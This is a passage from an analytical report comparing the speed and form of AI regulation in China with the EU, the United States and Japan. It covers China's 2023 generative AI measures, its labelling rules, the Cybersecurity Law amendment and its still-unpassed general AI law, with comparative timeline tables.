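The plans do not explain the change. In MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), an official in the legislature's research office describes the approach as tailored. That description and the State Council's promise of separate rules for data, computing power and algorithms suggest that Beijing now prefers several narrow instruments to one broad law. It probably also wants to avoid burdening an industry it is trying to build up. British ministers, who do face elections, gave similar reasons for waiting.

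China's legislature can move quickly when the leadership wants a law. It gave a bill on cross-border corruption a first reading in August 2026, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and passed it just over ten weeks later. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the same session ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, although the legislature did not yet have a domestic AI bill to read.

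The August session also reviewed changes to the road traffic law, including a new chapter on autonomous vehicles. In March 2021, the police ministry had published a draft with provisions on self-driving cars. ADVANT Nctm attributes the slow progress to a technical problem, because the existing law assumes a human driver who can hold a licence and collect penalty points. China's legislature does not face voters, but it had the same trouble adapting an old statute to a new technology as Western legislatures do.

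Chinese statute addresses AI in one place, an article that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law and that took effect in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Rimjhim Singh reported that lawmakers had first reviewed the amendment only the month before they approved it. British ministers used the same shortcut when they added an AI clause to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. The Chinese article imposes few direct duties on developers because it mainly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical standards and monitoring risks.

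### Comparing like with like

China's 2023 measures are an agency document, while the EU's AI Act is a statute. Commentators often compare the two anyway, which makes China look several times faster.

| Type | Example | First public step | First duty in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese agency rule | Synthetic media provisions | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Chinese agency rule | Generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
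| Chinese agency rule | Labelling rules | September 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months |
| US executive action | Biden's reporting requirement | October 2023 | By January 2024 | 3 months |
| Chinese statute | General AI law | June 2023 | None | 3 years 6 months so far |
| EU statute | AI Act | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| US federal statute | Romney's bill and its successors | December 2024 | None | 2 years so far |

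Executive bodies in China and the United States took between three and eleven months to put AI rules in place. The EU's legislators took more than three years to pass a general AI statute, and those of China and the United States have not passed one. In this small sample, whether a rule is an executive measure or a statute predicts speed much better than whether the government faces elections. Japan is a partial exception. Its parliament passed an AI law in about three months in 2025, but that law mainly promotes the technology and sets no penalties for companies. China was about five months ahead of the United States, since its generative AI measures took effect in August 2023 and American companies were reporting by the following January.

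The examples differ in scope. President Biden's order could make a few companies report on their models, but the old defence law behind it allowed little more. The Chinese regulator could set conditions for every public chatbot in the country. Laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, passed by the legislature between 2016 and 2021, gave it a strong legal basis, so part of the work behind the four-month rule had taken years.

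Chinese agencies also face less resistance when they use broad powers. Chinese courts can't strike down an agency's measures, while companies and states regularly sue American agencies over theirs. This advantage comes from weak checks on the executive, which are not quite the same as an absence of elections. Federal judges in the United States are also unelected, and they delayed parts of the Dodd-Frank Act by years.

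Elections had a clearer effect on how long the rules lasted. A new president ended the American reporting duty on his first day in office, about a year after it took effect. The Chinese measures outlasted it, although "interim" is in their official title.

### What the fast route leaves out

The Chinese regulator consulted the public on the generative AI measures for about a month and changed them substantially. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve its quality. The regulator also exempted models that companies do not offer to the public and dropped a proposed schedule of fines, leaving penalties mostly to existing laws.

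Most of these changes helped developers. Users had less influence over the rest, including a requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values" and a ban on content that undermines state power. Much of the regulator's quick work extended existing censorship to a new kind of product. That is easier than deciding how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The EU requires such testing for the most capable models, but China's measures have no comparable requirement.

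Chinese agency rules face some checks after they are issued. Citizens and organisations can ask the legislature to review lower-level rules that conflict with higher law. *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao, 2026) counts a record 6,705 such requests in 2025. One request led Shanghai to stop refusing permanent residence registration to everyone with a criminal record. A successful challenge to rules on political speech seems much less likely.

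A statute would bring public drafts, several readings and a wider range of penalties. It would also be harder for one agency to rewrite, giving companies more certainty but making mistakes slower to correct. Beijing may reasonably prefer rules it can change in a few months while the technology is changing this fast. Emborg wanted the EU to get similar flexibility from delegated powers, but with an elected parliament able to block the changes.

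### The five dates

For an agency rule, the formal proposal is the published draft, because no bill goes before the legislature.

| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | August 2021 | Stanford researchers' report on foundation models, the same starting point as for the EU and the United States |
| First formal proposal | April 2023 | The regulator published draft measures |
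| Adoption | May 2023 | The regulator approved the revised text, which it published in July |
| First binding duty | August 2023 | Public generative AI services had to comply |
| First major revision | September 2025 | Separate labelling rules added duties for services and platforms |

China took two years to respond, half as long as the EU took for general-purpose models. Counting from ChatGPT's release, China took eight and a half months and the EU took two years and eight months. These figures somewhat overstate China's speed, because its measures cover only services offered to the public and deal mostly with their content and data. A developer could train a very capable model for its own use without being subject to them.
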